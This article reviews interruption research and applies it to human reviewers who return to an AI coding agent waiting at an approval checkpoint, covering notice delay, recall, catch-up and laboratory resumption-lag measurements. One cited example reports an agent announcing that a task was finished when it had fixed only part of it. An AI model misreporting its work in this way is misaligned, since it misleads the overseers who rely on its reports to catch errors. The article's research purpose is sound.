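# Resumption Lag When Human Reviewers Return to an Interrupted AI Agent Task

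## What happens when an agent stops for approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, editing files, running commands and calling other software. Many agents stop at certain points, called approval checkpoints, and wait for a person to allow, reject or correct what they have done or propose to do. The person who answers is the reviewer, whether or not that person set the task. By then the agent may have been working for half an hour, and the reviewer has often turned to something else and has to get back into the agent's task before judging the request. Psychologists who study interruptions use the term resumption lag for the time between turning back to a suspended task and taking the first meaningful action on it. Hardly anyone has timed it at agent checkpoints, so most available figures come from other tasks.

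### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer who maintains a web shop asks a coding agent at 10:00 to let customers choose a delivery date, then starts writing a planning document. By 10:25 the agent has finished most of the code. Its next step is to change the database of live orders by adding a column for the chosen date and deleting an older shipping-date column. The agent stops and asks for approval. Developers tend to want a stop here. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of 203 surveyed coding-agent users wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

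The agent waits six minutes because the reviewer is writing. This is the notice delay, the time before the reviewer sees the agent's request and turns to it. Checking a status display does not always shorten the delay, because the display can be out of date. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) describes a workspace built for returning to agent work, in which one label still read "working" after the agent had reported that it was done.

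At 10:30:50 she sees the notification and takes ten seconds to finish her sentence. In her work on the document, those ten seconds are an interruption lag, the short time between a warning to leave a task and leaving it. They are also the end of the notice delay for the agent's task.

At 10:31 she turns to the agent. Her gap, the time since she last attended to its task, is now 31 minutes, and the resumption lag begins. She spends part of the lag recalling what she asked for and what she already knew, including that the warehouse will still read the old column until Friday. (In the memory-for-goals model, an unused goal loses activation, which determines how quickly and reliably it can be recalled.) She spends the rest catching up on what the agent did during the gap, which she can't recall because she never knew it. For example, the agent has written a script that will copy the old dates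 into the new column and has rewritten the code of a sales report to match. In practice the two parts overlap, because reading what the agent did also reminds her of what she wanted.

Judgement time starts once she understands the context. Deleting the old column today would break the warehouse's system, so she allows the new column, rejects the deletion and gives the reason. Then she goes back to the document, rereads her last paragraph and writes the next sentence half a minute later.

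### What one checkpoint costs

The elapsed time of the whole episode is a plain sum:

notice delay + recall + catch-up + judgement time + answering + resumption lag on the document

The durations below are illustrative. Nobody measured them.

| Part | Elapsed | Reviewer's time | Agent's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice delay | 6:00 | – | 6:00 |
| Recall | 0:20 | 0:20 | 0:20 |
| Catch-up | 1:30 | 1:30 | 1:30 |
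| Judgement time | 1:00 | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| Answering | 0:10 | 0:10 | 0:10 |
| Resuming the document | 0:30 | 0:30 | – |
| Total | 9:30 | 3:30 | 9:00 |

The last two columns overlap by three minutes, while the reviewer is working on the request and the agent is waiting for her. Adding 3:30 to 9:00 makes sense only after weighting each kind of minute, because a minute of a developer's attention is rarely worth the same as a minute of agent idle time.

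*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) does assign costs to them. In its mathematical model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time. The total cost has four terms: a charge for every period a task is unfinished, a charge for each search the agent makes for the answer on its own, a fee for each question it submits and a fee for each answer the person gives. The submission fee represents the interruption, and it applies even if the agent finds the answer and withdraws the question before the person replies. That fits the web-shop case well enough, since a notification can break the developer's concentration whether or not she answers.

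The answering fee is harder to accept here because it is the same for every task and every gap, whether the reviewer looked away two minutes ago or comes back the next morning. If recall and catch-up take longer after a longer gap, a flat fee will be too low for questions that arrive late. This simplification is reasonable in a model built to decide which agent should ask and when, but it leaves out the extra time a reviewer may need after a longer gap.

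A single request therefore causes two resumptions. The developer resumes the agent's task at 10:31 and her own document at 10:34. Laboratory studies usually time one return per interruption, and her return to the document resembles the one they time. Couffe and Michael (2017), in *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions*, define an interruption by four criteria: a person suspends a primary task temporarily, the person intends to return and complete it, an event introduces a new task, and that event may come from outside or from the person's own mind. Her break from the planning document meets all four. The document also stays exactly as she left it, and the last sentence on the screen serves as a cue, something that helps retrieve a suspended goal.

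The agent's task fits less neatly because it continued while the reviewer's attention was elsewhere. Hapuarachchi and Edwards give the example of a builder who asks an agent to keep line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet and goes to a meeting. After an hour, the agent announces that it has finished, though it has fixed only the preview. Even a builder who remembers the request perfectly has to look at the change to discover this. Hapuarachchi and Edwards distinguish between keeping the agent running, finding the right workspace again, and context recovery, their term for reconstructing the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next step. Existing tools handle the first reasonably well. Context recovery roughly covers recall, catch-up and the beginning of judgement.

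### Three quantities that are not resumption lag

Resumption lag can be confused, first, with the time until a person returns to a task, which includes everything the person does while away, even lunch. The often-quoted "23 minutes" for office interruptions is a time until return. In the web-shop case, the developer was away from the agent for 31 minutes and needed 1 minute 50 seconds to get back into its task, and neither time can be predicted from the other.

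Total time lost includes both resumptions, the judgement, and any time lost afterwards to slower work or mistakes. If the developer forgets about the warehouse and has to restore the deleted column that evening, the repair counts towards the total time lost but not the resumption lag.

The agent's idle time depends mostly on the notice delay and can be very long. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude agents, a request can stay pending indefinitely, and developers can shut the process down and resume it later if the answer may be slow. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) covers five harnesses, the software that runs a model's tools and handles its requests, and four of them wait without a limit. A request that arrives at six in the evening can leave an agent idle for fourteen hours, even if the reviewer's resumption lag in the morning is only two minutes. In the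 model by Wang and colleagues, however, an agent with a pending question continues any work that does not depend on the answer, so it may hardly be idle at all.

### How experiments time the lag

The standard method for measuring resumption lag comes from *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003). Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned missions for simulated tanks, with limited fuel and munitions. The software interrupted them ten times in each 20-minute session, for about 30 seconds each time, to classify aircraft and missile sites on a radar-like display. Resumption lag was the time between the tank screen's return and the participant's first mouse click or key press. The software moved the cursor to the upper left corner and deactivated every window so that participants couldn't tell from the screen where they had left off.

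People pause between actions even when nothing interrupts them, so the interruption accounts for only part of the time before that first click. Trafton and colleagues therefore subtracted each participant's average time between actions from that participant's average resumption lag and called the result the disruption score. Participants differed a lot in their ordinary pace, so the subtraction also removed much of the noise. By the third session, the disruption score averaged slightly over a second.

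A more recent study, *Souffleur* (2026), tested a glanceable display for spoken conversations with an AI agent, though it did not involve approvals. After interruptions of 60 to 74 seconds, the median resumption lag, measured to the participant's first words, was 2.9 seconds in one display condition and 3.3 in the other, with no reliable difference. In 38 of 39 conversations, those words fell under the same topic as before the break, but a stricter check of the transcripts by a language model found that only 33 of 39 participants' openings continued the suspended topic. So a quick first action is not always a correct return to the task, even when the conversation has not moved on during the break.

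Both methods can mismeasure resumption lag at an approval checkpoint. The reviewer's first click often opens a list of changes, which is part of catching up and not yet work on the decision, so timing to that click gives too short a lag. The next logged event may be the answer itself, so timing to that event also includes the time spent judging. The true lag ends somewhere between the two, and researchers can't observe that moment unless they ask reviewers to think aloud or build the interface to separate the steps.

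Worse, the reviewer may skip the recovery. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. These are self-reports, so careful reading is probably rarer. An approval two seconds after the request appears could come from someone who never left the task or from someone who has no idea what the agent is doing. Hapuarachchi and Edwards have planned but not yet run a study that would distinguish the two. A return would count as successful only if the person still knows what the task was for, can describe what the agent changed and gives it a sensible next instruction.

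Total task time captures delays that show up after the first action, but it can hide the resumption lag in two ways. First, a small lag is easy to lose among differences between people. If each of ten interruptions in a 20-minute session added four seconds, the total would rise by 40 seconds, or about 3%. Second, people can make up for the lag by working faster afterward. Couffe and Michael review studies in which people finished the interrupted task faster than usual, apparently by speeding up after they resumed, and one in which interruptions sped up simple or repetitive tasks but not complex ones. In such a study, the total can fall even if every return is slow. Couffe and Michael recommend measuring the resumption lag to study the return itself.

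### Kinds of checkpoint in 2026

What the reviewer has to recover depends on what the agent asks for. The most familiar request is for permission to take one action, as with the database change. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex usually edits files inside the project freely under the preset, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a general-purpose personal agent, the request contains the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale. The reviewer can read this quickly, but whether the action is a good idea may still depend on half an hour of earlier steps. Anthropic's documentation also lists answers other than yes or no: approving with changes, approving all matching actions in future, suggesting an alternative and redirecting the agent entirely.

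When an agent asks a clarifying question, it is requesting information instead of consent. In Anthropic's system, the agent can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four suggested answers. I expect reviewers to need less catching up for these questions than for approval requests, because the missing information is usually their own intention, but nobody has timed the difference.

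The third kind is review of finished work. When GitHub's Copilot agent completes a coding task, it requests a review of a pull request (a set of proposed changes), which GitHub advises checking thoroughly before merging. The task is already finished, so a long notice delay only postpones delivery. But the reviewer has the most to catch up on, because they must understand the whole job at once. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 52% check the result at the end and 31% review changes step by step. Some tools also add a checkpoint before the work starts. In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code studies the project and proposes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source until the reviewer approves the plan.

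Fewer individual actions now reach a person. Anthropic's page on permission modes describes an "auto mode", the default for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the person. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer agent as an option for Codex. Auto mode blocks production migrations by default, so it would probably block the web-shop agent's action, notify the developer and let them approve it afterwards. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to ordinary approval prompts. A developer who first hears from the agent at that point has more to catch up on than the one who answered at 10:31, including why the second model kept blocking actions.

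## How a suspended task is remembered

When the developer in the web-shop example turns back to the agent at 10:31, she has to recall what she asked for and that the warehouse still reads the old shipping-date column. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) gives a prominent account of whether such facts come to mind, and how fast. They use "goal" to mean a mental representation of an intention to finish a task, bring about some state of the world or take an action. They argue that people keep goals in the same memory as everything else, so goals fade and interfere with each other as other memories do.

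Earlier models mostly assumed that people remember suspended goals perfectly. They kept goals on a stack, a last-in, first-out list in which finishing a subgoal uncovers the larger goal beneath it, intact. Altmann and Trafton think researchers adopted the stack for convenience while studying other things, and that psychologists later mistook it for a finding. There was some evidence that memory treats goals specially. Goschke and Kuhl found in 1993 that people remember a short script better when they are about to act it out than when they will only watch someone else do it. Altmann and Trafton reply that the participants had two seconds to rehearse before the memory test, a long time in their model, and predict that the advantage will shrink without those two seconds.

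### What brings a goal to mind

The memory-for-goals model runs on ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking developed by John Anderson and colleagues, with its goal stack switched off. Every item in memory has a level of activation. When a person tries to recall what she was doing, she retrieves whichever goal is most active at that moment, and that goal directs what she does next. A goal's activation rises each time she retrieves it and declines between retrievals. Activation also fluctuates at random, so if one goal is usually only slightly more active than the others, she will sometimes retrieve one of the others instead.

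Old goals stay in memory after a person has finished with them. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the expected activation of the most active goal other than the one she wants. The goal she wants is the one most likely to come to mind if its activation is above that level, but not if it is below.

A new goal therefore has to become more active than the interference level before it can direct behavior. Under the model's strengthening constraint, this takes time because the person has to attend to the goal repeatedly, at most once every 100 milliseconds in the simulation. But a goal that was very active while in use still competes strongly with newer goals after the person has moved on. Altmann and Trafton calculate that the best compromise is roughly one to two seconds of strengthening per goal in a puzzle where a new goal arises about every seven seconds. Doubling the strengthening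 time raises a new goal's peak activation by about 0.35, but raises the interference level by about 0.69 if the time is doubled for every goal.

The priming constraint matters most for resumption. Newer goals become more active than a suspended one, and without a cue, only a chance fluctuation can make the suspended goal the most active again. A cue adds activation to the goals linked to it, but the link forms only if the person had the cue and the goal in mind together before leaving the task. The cue therefore has to be present both at suspension and at the return. It can be something on the screen or a thought, including general knowledge of the task, and it works best when it is linked to few other goals. In a later experiment, reported in *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004), people resumed faster if they could see the task during an eight-second warning before they had to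 leave it.

An approval checkpoint can easily fail to supply such a cue. At 10:00 the developer was looking at the request she had typed. At 10:31 she is looking at a database command that did not exist when she left, and the tool may have scrolled her request out of sight. The command names the old column, and what she knows about that column may remind her of the warehouse. A dialog that shows only a tool's name and two buttons would be a weaker cue, because she has seen the same dialog before many other decisions. These are inferences from a model much older than coding agents, but they follow from it fairly directly.

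### How much time decay adds

The model's activation equation is short:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved it, and T is the time since she formed it. Altmann and Trafton derive this equation from ACT-R's fuller rule, m = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d)), which adds up a contribution from every past use, where tⱼ is the time since use j and d is a decay rate that modelers usually set to 0.5. If the uses are spread evenly over the goal's life, the sum is 2n/√T, and Altmann and Trafton drop the 2 because it raises every goal's activation by the same amount. The short form fits a suspended goal even better than an evenly used one. If someone thinks of a goal ten times in quick succession and then leaves, each use contributes about 1/√T, so the sum is already about n/√T.

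ACT-R converts activation into retrieval time with a second rule:

retrieval time = F · e^(−m)

F is a scaling constant called the latency factor. Altmann and Trafton list it among their parameters at its default of 1.0, although they don't write the rule out. Putting the two equations together gives F√T / n, so retrieval time grows with the square root of the goal's age. For a goal that someone has retrieved ten times, with F at one second:

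| Age of the goal (T) | Activation (m) | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.50 | 0.2 s |
| 60 s | 0.26 | 0.8 s |
| 600 s | −0.90 | 2.4 s |

The parameters are illustrative. Nobody has estimated n or F for people reviewing an agent's work, and a goal retrieved twenty times would take half as long to retrieve again at every age. The unit of time is also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a goal strengthened for half a second (n = 5) falls below zero activation several seconds before the next goal arrives at seven seconds. With T in seconds, that goal would stay above zero for 25 seconds. The example works if T counts the simulation's 100-millisecond cycles, which would make every time in the table about three times as long, up to nearly eight seconds for the oldest goal.

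The bottom row also needs a qualification. Altmann and Trafton set the retrieval threshold at zero activation, and attempts to retrieve an item below that threshold fail. With n at 10 and T in seconds, activation reaches zero after 100 seconds. At 600 seconds, the person would fail to retrieve the goal without help, so the 2.4-second retrieval time would not apply. A cue that added one unit of activation would bring the goal back above the threshold, and retrieval would then take about 0.9 seconds.

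Either way, the decay of one goal adds only seconds. Extended well past the tested range, the formula gives 4.3 seconds for the developer's 31-minute gap and 22 seconds for a request left overnight for fourteen hours. The curve also flattens, so after ten minutes away, an eleventh adds about an eighth of a second. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis use this flattening to explain why some earlier experiments found no effect of interruption length. Those experiments used interruptions of 30 seconds and almost three minutes, which may have been too long to show the steep part of the curve.

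A reviewer usually needs to recall more than one fact. Retrieving ten separate goals at 0.8 seconds each would take eight seconds, but people who complain about losing track of a task often mean a delay of minutes. If a reviewer needs three minutes before she can judge a request, slow retrieval of her own goals is unlikely to account for most of that time.

Competition from newer goals is a bigger obstacle than the passage of time itself. Suppose the developer's goal for the document is five seconds old when she turns to the agent, and she has retrieved both goals ten times. The document goal has an activation of 1.5, and the agent goal, which is 31 minutes old, has −1.5. A cue would have to raise the agent goal's activation by three units just to match the document goal's. This may be why someone can look at an agent's request and keep thinking about the paragraph she was writing.

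### The evidence from a puzzle

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move disks from peg to peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the bottom disk, a player has to clear the ones above it, so she keeps setting goals aside and coming back to them. In data from an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, players of four-disk problems took 9.7 seconds on the first move, when they had to plan, and just over two seconds on easy moves. The simulation accounted for 99% of the variance in move times on four-disk problems and 95% on five-disk ones. When Altmann and Trafton disabled goal retrieval, so that the simulation had to plan afresh from the visible state of the puzzle, it accounted for only 52% of the variance on five-disk problems.

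The model's close fit to move times is weak evidence for it, because a simulation with a goal stack fits them equally well. The errors are better evidence. The stack-based simulation never loses a goal, so it solves every problem in the fewest possible moves, and people don't. Altmann and Trafton fitted their model to the times and then, without adjusting it, predicted how many moves players would need. For four disks, it predicted 17.7 and players needed 19.2, where a perfect solution takes 15. For five disks, it predicted 50.6 and players needed 53.5, where a perfect solution takes 31. It is impressive for a model of forgetting that both predictions were within 10% of the actual number.

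The puzzle is very different from a code review. Its goals were suspended for about five to ten seconds, all of them belonged to one task, and nobody interrupted the players. Experiments with real interruptions have since supported the basic prediction over short gaps. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), for example, found that people took longer to retrieve a goal when it had been suspended longer or when the interruption was more complex, and concluded that processing limits may matter as much as time. In some laboratory tasks, however, people are slower to return to something they left a moment ago than to something they left earlier, which is the reverse of what decay predicts. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that their model can't explain this result, and a goal stack can't explain it either.

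*A memory for goals model of prospective memory* extends the same mechanisms to remembering to do something later, and shows how something a person sees can bring back an earlier intention. The warehouse fact works like this for the developer. Since 10:00 she has in effect intended to object if anyone touches the old column, and she needs to see the column's name to remember that intention.

### The problem state

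Memory for goals treats "what I was doing" as a single thing. In *Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum*, Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst divide it into a control representation, which tracks which task a person is on, and a problem state, which is the working information she needs partway through a step, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. They argue that people can run several tasks at once but can hold only one problem state at a time. If a person switches to a task that needs its own problem state, the old one goes into ordinary memory, where it decays as Altmann and Trafton describe, and she has to retrieve it later. The two theories are compatible if "goal" in the 2002 model means the problem state.

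The evidence for the bottleneck comes from experiments by Borst and Taatgen, which Salvucci and colleagues summarize. In one, participants alternated between solving subtraction problems and typing text. The tasks interfered with each other most when both required participants to keep something in mind between steps. A combined driving and navigation task gave a similar result.

This account focuses on what the person is holding in mind when the interruption arrives, rather than how long it lasts. If the developer has just finished a paragraph, she loses little by answering the agent. If she is halfway through a sentence that depends on three figures she has just looked up, the database question will displace them. According to Salvucci and colleagues, this helps explain why interruptions at the boundary between large subtasks are less disruptive than interruptions in the middle of small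 ones. This account also suggests that a request needing no working information, such as permission to run a harmless command, should leave the document's problem state in place, while one that makes her trace a migration script will displace it.

One of Salvucci and colleagues' examples, however, fits the theory awkwardly. They say that following a moving target with a cursor needs no problem state, so a person should be able to keep the interrupted task's working information in place and resume without retrieving it. Yet in an experiment they cite, people took about half a second longer to resume after a tracking task than after a blank screen, and the whole lag was only 1 to 1.5 seconds. Their explanation is that tracking leaves less time to rehearse the interrupted goal. That is plausible, but if the information had stayed in place, people would not have needed to rehearse it.

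Their simulations show how much rehearsal could matter. During a five-second interruption with nothing else to do, the simulation rehearsed the problem state 24 times, and it then retrieved it in 47 milliseconds. Retrieval took 326 milliseconds after five rehearsals and 707 after two. In a simulation of the tank-planning experiment by Trafton and colleagues, with no warning and no rehearsal, retrieval failed after one second and the simulation had to work out the state of the task from the screen. A reviewer who has been writing for half an hour is surely closest to that last case. She has no reason to rehearse the agent's task while she writes, and doing so would make her document worse.

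### Remembering the place

People returning to a task also have to find their place on the screen, which the memory for goals theory did not originally address. Ratwani and Trafton (2006), in *Now, where was I?*, tracked the eyes of eleven students who were copying the odd numbers from a column of 22 numbers. Instant messages with an addition problem interrupted them for about ten seconds, early and late in the column. The students resumed partway down the column rather than at the top. After early interruptions, at about the sixth number on average, their eyes went back to around the sixth. After late ones, at about the fifteenth, they went back to around the eleventh and worked forward from there.

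That shows people return to roughly the right area, but they might have been using something other than memory for location. In *Spatial memory guides task resumption*, Ratwani and Trafton (2008) tested this by changing the interrupting task. Eighteen students did sums for 15 seconds, and another eighteen judged whether pairs of rotated letters or digits matched, which uses spatial memory. The rotation group took 4.5 seconds to resume and the addition group took 4.0. The rotation group's eyes also landed farther from where they had left off, an average of 3.5 cells away compared with 2.6. Rotation wasn't the harder task, since students answered more rotation problems than sums, with the same accuracy.

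Half a second is short, but it is about the size of the effects that the memory models are meant to explain. Ratwani and Trafton suggest that the two kinds of memory work together. Remembering the place guides a person's eyes to the right cue, which brings back the goal.

Memory for location works only if what the reviewer is looking for is still where she left it. The column of numbers came back unchanged after every interruption, but an agent's workspace usually doesn't. The transcript has grown, files have changed, and the request may be at the bottom of a page she last saw from the top. Her memory would help her find the right window or panel, but within the panel it might lead her to where the text used to be.

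### Rebuilding instead of remembering

Salvucci (2010), in *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption*, argues that people resume many tasks mainly by reconstruction, which means looking at the task again and taking in the information they need to continue. For these tasks, he thinks the problem-state theory and the spatial account put too much emphasis on memory. In the simulations he had published with Taatgen and Borst, the model looked at the task again when retrieval failed. In the 2010 paper, he presents computational models of two tasks to show how reconstruction can account for resumption lags.

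The accounts overlap, and a person could easily do all of these things within one return. But they disagree about what should make her slow. Some entries in this comparison are inferences from the theories and not predictions that anyone has tested:

| Account | What slows the return | Effect of a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for goals | No rehearsal, or no cue linked to the goal | Slower, but by less with each extra minute |
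| Problem state | Both tasks need working information at the switch | None if the information stayed in place; otherwise as above |
| Spatial memory | The other task uses spatial memory, or the layout has changed | Likely to blur the place |
| Reconstruction | More to look at, or harder to find | None if the screen still shows everything needed |

An experiment could test whether reviewers mostly remember a suspended task or reconstruct it from the screen by varying the length of the gap and the amount of information shown independently. If they mostly remember it, the lag should increase with the gap even when the screen shows everything. If they mostly reconstruct it, the lag should depend on how much they have to read, and a reviewer away for an hour should resume about as quickly as one away for five minutes, provided the agent did nothing in the meantime.

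After gaps as long as the developer's, people seem to reconstruct anything the screen can show them rather than retrieve it from memory. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she can reread a twenty-word request in five seconds. By the formula, retrieving the goal after 31 minutes takes about as long, and unlike rereading, it can fail when activation is low.

But a reviewer can't reconstruct what nobody wrote down. The warehouse's dependence on the old column appears nowhere in the agent's workspace, so if the developer forgets it, she will approve the deletion. Forgetting it would probably also shorten her resumption lag, because she would have less to think about. Memory for goals therefore matters more at approval checkpoints than its few seconds of delay suggest, because reviewers are often consulted for their unwritten knowledge.

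### Steps the reviewer never knew

Memory for goals theory covers only what a person once had in mind. The developer's n is zero for the agent's script for copying the old dates, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Better cues wouldn't help her because she has no memory of the script to retrieve. The same is true of nearly everything in the task for a colleague who reviews it but didn't set it. Even if she knows the warehouse and the database well, she has no suspended goal to resume.

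Reconstruction applies more widely, because people can read things they have never seen before. But in the interruption experiments behind these theories, the main task did not change while the participant was away, so the lags they explain do not include time spent catching up on changes.

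## Lags measured in the laboratory

Most laboratory experiments on interruptions find resumption lags of one to seven seconds. The participants programmed a video recorder, moved disks between pegs or answered questions about letters and digits. None of them reviewed an agent's work, so their lags apply to approval checkpoints only by analogy.

### How the lag grows with time away

The most detailed measurements come from three experiments that Monk and colleagues published in 2008. Participants programmed a simulated video recorder by entering a show's start time, end time, day and channel with on-screen buttons. The details stayed in view on an index card beside the monitor. Every few seconds the recorder vanished, and participants had to use the mouse to follow an airplane symbol that moved erratically until the recorder came back.

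In the first experiment, twelve students spent 3, 8 or 13 seconds on the airplane each time. Their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, about 0.6 seconds longer than the 0.95 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted them. Each extra second away added about 0.03 seconds to the lag.

The second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. A logarithmic curve fitted the average lags of the eleven usable participants very closely:

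lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 · ln(seconds away)

This gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after 3 seconds away, 1.52 after 13 and 1.80 after 58. Each doubling of the time away adds about 0.13 seconds. Monk and colleagues conclude that the lag begins to level off between 13 and 23 seconds, and they advise people who alternate between tasks to switch at least every 15 seconds. Their conclusion relies heavily on differences that were not statistically significant in a sample of eleven people. Their data also follow a logarithmic curve, which has no point at which it levels off.

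Extending the curve to the web-shop developer's 31-minute gap gives a lag of 2.5 seconds. Monk and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions about gaps longer than one minute. But even if the true lag were four times as long, remembering the next click would take only ten seconds.

In *Very Brief Interruptions Result in Resumption Cost*, Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton (2004) blanked the recorder's screen for a quarter of a second, one second or five seconds, and gave participants nothing else to do in that time. The lags were 0.97, 0.97 and 1.12 seconds, against 0.71 seconds between uninterrupted clicks. They interpret the delay after even the shortest blank as a sign that goals decay quickly. But decay should be steepest at the start, and the lag was no longer after one second than after a quarter of a second. Perhaps participants mostly needed the extra time to reorient themselves when the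 screen reappeared.

Lags are longer in tasks that take more thought. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, had twenty students rearrange colored disks on three pegs to match a picture. Students planned each six-move solution for at least eight seconds before they began. After the third move of some problems, they rated their mood on one checklist for 6 seconds or on three checklists for 18 seconds. The next move took 4.9 seconds after the short interruption and 6.1 seconds after the long one, compared with 2.7 seconds without an interruption. Telling students in advance how long they would be away made no difference.

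Radović and Manzey (2019) also found that people took longer to resume after longer interruptions, in a study with interruptions of up to 30 seconds. They analyzed data from 65 students who had learned eight questions about a picture, such as whether a dot was white or black and whether a number was odd or even. The students had to remember the fixed order of the questions because nothing on the screen showed which came next. During interruptions they watched a series of numbers and responded whenever one matched the number two places earlier. The first answer after a 6-second interruption took 2.0 seconds longer than an uninterrupted answer to the same question, and the first answer after a 30-second interruption took 3.7 seconds longer.

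Some of these studies report the whole lag and others only the part added by the interruption. The table makes their figures comparable.

| Task and interruption | Time away | Normal time per step | Extra time on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorder, blank screen | 0.25 s | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Video recorder, blank screen | 5 s | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
| Video recorder, airplane | 3–13 s | 0.9 s | 0.6 s |
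| Disk puzzle, one mood checklist | 6 s | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Disk puzzle, three mood checklists | 18 s | 2.7 s | 3.4 s |
| Eight questions, number matching | 6 s | 2.4 s | 2.0 s |
| Eight questions, number matching | 30 s | 2.4 s | 3.7 s |

The task makes a bigger difference here than the time away. After six seconds away, people took several times as long to resume the disk puzzle as people using the video recorder took after an interruption of similar length. Resuming seems to take longer in tasks where a single step normally takes longer. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, a reviewer weighing a database change should expect a longer lag than someone looking for the next button, even after the same time away. The table has only three tasks, though, and they differ in many other ways.

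Some experiments also find no effect of interruption length. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports extra times of 0.49 to 0.64 seconds, depending on where in the task the interruption came, but no effect of how long it lasted. In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, the total extra time was only 0.23 seconds, which leaves little room for length to have an effect.

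### An early study that found no effect of length

*What makes interruptions disruptive?* (Gillie and Broadbent, 1989) was for years the standard reference on interruption length. Participants played a text adventure game in which they memorized a list of five or seven items and moved between locations to collect them. Partway through some lists, the computer switched to mental arithmetic for 30 seconds in one experiment and two and three-quarter minutes in another, with ten players in each. Neither interruption slowed the players by a statistically significant amount, and Gillie and Broadbent concluded that length alone does not make an interruption disruptive.

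Monk and colleagues reply that both interruptions were long enough for decay to have already flattened, and that the measure was too coarse. The flattening explains why the two lengths gave similar results. The longer interruption should add only a third of a second to the lag if the 2008 curve is extended beyond its tested range. But flattening can't explain why neither interruption differed from no interruption, because people should be about as slow to resume after interruptions that long as they will ever get.

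The coarse measure better explains that. Gillie and Broadbent averaged the time players took to collect each item, around 20 seconds. Only two or three items remained after the interruption, so an extra three seconds on the first of them would have raised the average by 1 to 1.5 seconds. With ten players, an effect of that size is easy to miss. The players did take longer on interrupted lists, by 2.3 seconds per item in the first experiment and 2.6 in the second, but the samples were too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

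The players could also protect themselves by rehearsing what was left on their list before starting the arithmetic problem. The problem appeared at once, but they didn't have to start on it immediately. Gillie and Broadbent noticed this and made the next interruption impossible to postpone.

*Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) found that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes impaired reading comprehension, visual search and monitoring. In the monitoring task, the effect did not grow in proportion to the length of the interruption.

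### What people do while they are away

Gillie and Broadbent did find disruption when they changed the interrupting task. In their third experiment, players read 32 words aloud and then tried to write them down. They took 21.7 seconds per item on interrupted lists and 18.4 on the others. That result is hard to interpret because the players seem to have been slower on the interrupted lists even before the interruption. The fourth experiment is clearer. Players had to decode letters into digits before doing each sum, and the interruption lasted 51 seconds on average. Afterwards they needed 26.0 seconds per item, compared with 22.4 seconds at the same stage of an uninterrupted list. In an earlier experiment, players had done simple arithmetic for more than three times as long without a detectable effect.

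Monk and colleagues compared three interruptions in their third video-recorder experiment, with twelve students in each group. One group looked at a blank screen, one followed the airplane, and one heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and judged whether it came before or after the previous letter in the alphabet. The groups' average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively.

The letter task also made the lag grow faster with time away. Each extra second away added 0.039 seconds to the lag in that group, compared with 0.013 in the airplane group and 0.011 with a blank screen. These slopes are not very precise. The airplane group's slope was less than half of what the same task had produced in the two earlier experiments.

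The largest differences come from a later disk-puzzle experiment by Hodgetts and Jones. They hid the target picture once students had planned their moves, so the students had to continue from memory. All the interruptions lasted nine seconds. The next move took 2.0 seconds with no interruption, 2.8 after a blank screen, 5.2 after four easy sums and 6.8 after one hard sum. The hard sum added four seconds to the lag compared with the blank screen, while tripling the time away in the mood-checklist experiment added only 1.2 seconds.

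Hodgetts and Jones also checked whether hard sums slow people down on whatever they do next. When students did the sums between two puzzles, the difficulty of the sums had no reliable effect on how long they took to plan the second one. The difficulty mattered only when students had to keep an unfinished plan in mind while calculating.

The reason a demanding task does this is less clear. Monk and colleagues think such a task leaves people less opportunity to rehearse what they were doing. Hodgetts and Jones are less sure, because students who looked at a blank screen for nine seconds could rehearse freely and still lost almost a second. They suggest that a hard task may draw on the activation that would otherwise keep the suspended goal available.

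Both explanations place the web-shop developer, who is busy writing, at the slow end of the range. Radović and Manzey found a hint that doing the other task well slows resumption. Among the 32 students who had learned the questions without a memory aid, those who matched numbers more accurately took longer to resume (a correlation of 0.62). The 33 students with a memory aid showed no such relation, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

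### After the first action

Resumption lag ends with the first action, even if the person is still working slowly. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of Recovery from Task Interruption*, found that responses keep speeding up after the first one, so the first response alone understates the delay. Suppose someone's first three actions take 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds longer than usual. The interruption has added 3.5 seconds, but a measure that stops at the first action records only 2.

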